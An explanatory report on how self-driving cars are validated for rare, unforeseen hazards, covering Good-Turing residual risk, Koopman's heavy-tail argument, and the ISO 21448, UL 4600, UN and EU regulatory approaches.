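In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme uses the Good-Turing estimate to describe residual risk, the risk that remains after testing. For a security test, this is the chance that an attacker will find a weakness that the tester missed. The estimate holds for an attacker with no more resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. A certification company could set limits on this risk and state the conditions under which its guarantee holds.

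Cars on public roads exceed that limit on resources. A fleet might encounter a million independent scenes a day, 100 times as many as in the example. The 12 unseen kinds of failure have an average frequency of about one in 10,000, so each would appear about 100 times on the first day, on average. The estimate is still useful for predicting this, but a 0.12% chance of an unseen kind of failure in each scene is far too high when the failures could injure someone.

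### Koopman's argument about rare surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that developers may never make a self-driving car safe enough by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them. His argument applies if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share come from many kinds that are each very rare.

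A hypothetical example shows how much the number of kinds of dangerous surprise matters. Two cars each encounter a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles, and their developers permanently fix how the cars handle each kind they encounter.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 1 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
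| Share of the danger left after 10 million miles | Less than 0.01% | 99.9% |

In the second case, the developer fixes about 100 kinds of failure in 10 million miles, leaving about 99,900. At 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives, a year of perfect fixes would remove only 2% of the danger.

The result is very different if fixes generalise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds belong to 100 families of 1,000, and fixing one kind fixes its whole family. The same 10 million miles would then remove about 63% of the danger. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. The best use of a search before release is also to check whether fixes generalise. After one failure in a flood, a tester can vary the depth of the water, the lighting and the road to see whether a fix works for floods in general.

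Koopman concludes that cars must also detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. In the second car's case, a safe response to 99% of surprises would cut the danger a hundredfold without anyone listing the kinds of surprise. But the car has to notice the surprise, and stopping isn't always safe. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" but says the industry has to get serious about how well it works. The San Francisco power cut showed that too many cars can need help at once.

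### The case for expanding while fixing

Developers who keep expanding can reply that a car doesn't have to handle every surprise to be safer than a human driver. Waymo kept adding cities to its freeway service, including Miami in May 2026, while it was still dealing with work zones. After California banned its driverless cars from freeways, the company told CBS News that its surface-street service was still operating safely and providing more than half a million trips a week.

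A forum exchange, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, raises the same issue for software in general. One participant points out that large technology companies build very complex programs by releasing them with bugs and fixing them as they come up. Another replies that those programs can be useful without being highly reliable.

Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence for the developers' side, but it doesn't refute Koopman, whose argument is about whether fixing failures one at a time can make the remaining ones rare enough. The repeated work-zone failures suggest that some fixes generalise poorly even within one well-known kind of situation.

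Developers could help settle this by publishing how often new kinds of failure appear per million miles. As a fleet gains experience in the same area, that rate should fall steadily if fixes generalise, but will hardly change if the tail is heavy and they don't. Developers would have to keep counting encounters with situations they had already learned to handle, because a situation that drops out of the records after its first failure will always look as if it occurred only once.

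### What safety standards ask about unknown situations

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, for example when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. It has separate chapters on known and unknown scenarios, and the chapter on unknown scenarios includes an evaluation of the remaining risk from hazardous ones.

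A company first sets an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, based on traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target for showing that it meets the criterion, such as a long drive without any hazardous behaviour. The definitions of these terms don't specify numbers, and they allow criteria that aren't numerical. If the criterion is one hazardous event per million kilometres, the zero-failure formula requires about three million kilometres without such an event for 95% confidence. A search that finds no failures cannot replace those kilometres, because it doesn't measure how often hazardous events occur.

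The 2022 edition is still the published one. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) lists a new edition that reached the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026, so a replacement probably won't be published soon.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must address what the developer doesn't know, and the company must update it when surprises occur in service. The abstract of Koopman's talk *ICSE keynote* (2022) traces the standard to years of work on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the parts of a car that use AI, including the data that developers use to train and test them.

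Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the terms in industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards. A driverless car operates in an open world, where many hazards have not been identified. ISO 21448's chapter on unknown scenarios partly addresses this, but the risk from those scenarios is still difficult to estimate.

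### The United Nations and European rules

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the first global framework for automated driving, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It also approved a companion UN Regulation. The global regulation is a template that countries can choose to use, while the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it.

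The UN Regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the participating countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, shortly before the vote, the drafts required a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer would have to present a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, then monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. Regulators would check whether the tested scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

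That wording gives a regulator grounds to reject a test plan that leaves out floods or work zones. It helps less with situations that neither side has thought of. For those, the rules depend mainly on monitoring after release. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests that a car must pass.

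How well this works will depend on how hard regulators look for gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal that would let regulators name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. A regulator with that power could run its own search. This would be useful because a manufacturer's tests tend to reflect its engineers' assumptions.

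The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that has signed up to the global regulations should begin its own process for adopting some or all of the new one. A country that concludes it can't do so must give the UN forum its reasons.

European Union rules have limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) provided for lifting that limit only for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The rules list basic test scenarios, and the approval authority can demand others.

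In one test, the car must stop for an object placed at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. The rules also require the car to avoid every collision with a road user in its path. But if the manufacturer chose an object the size of a standing child, and the authority accepted that, a car could pass this test without anyone checking whether it stops for a crawling baby.
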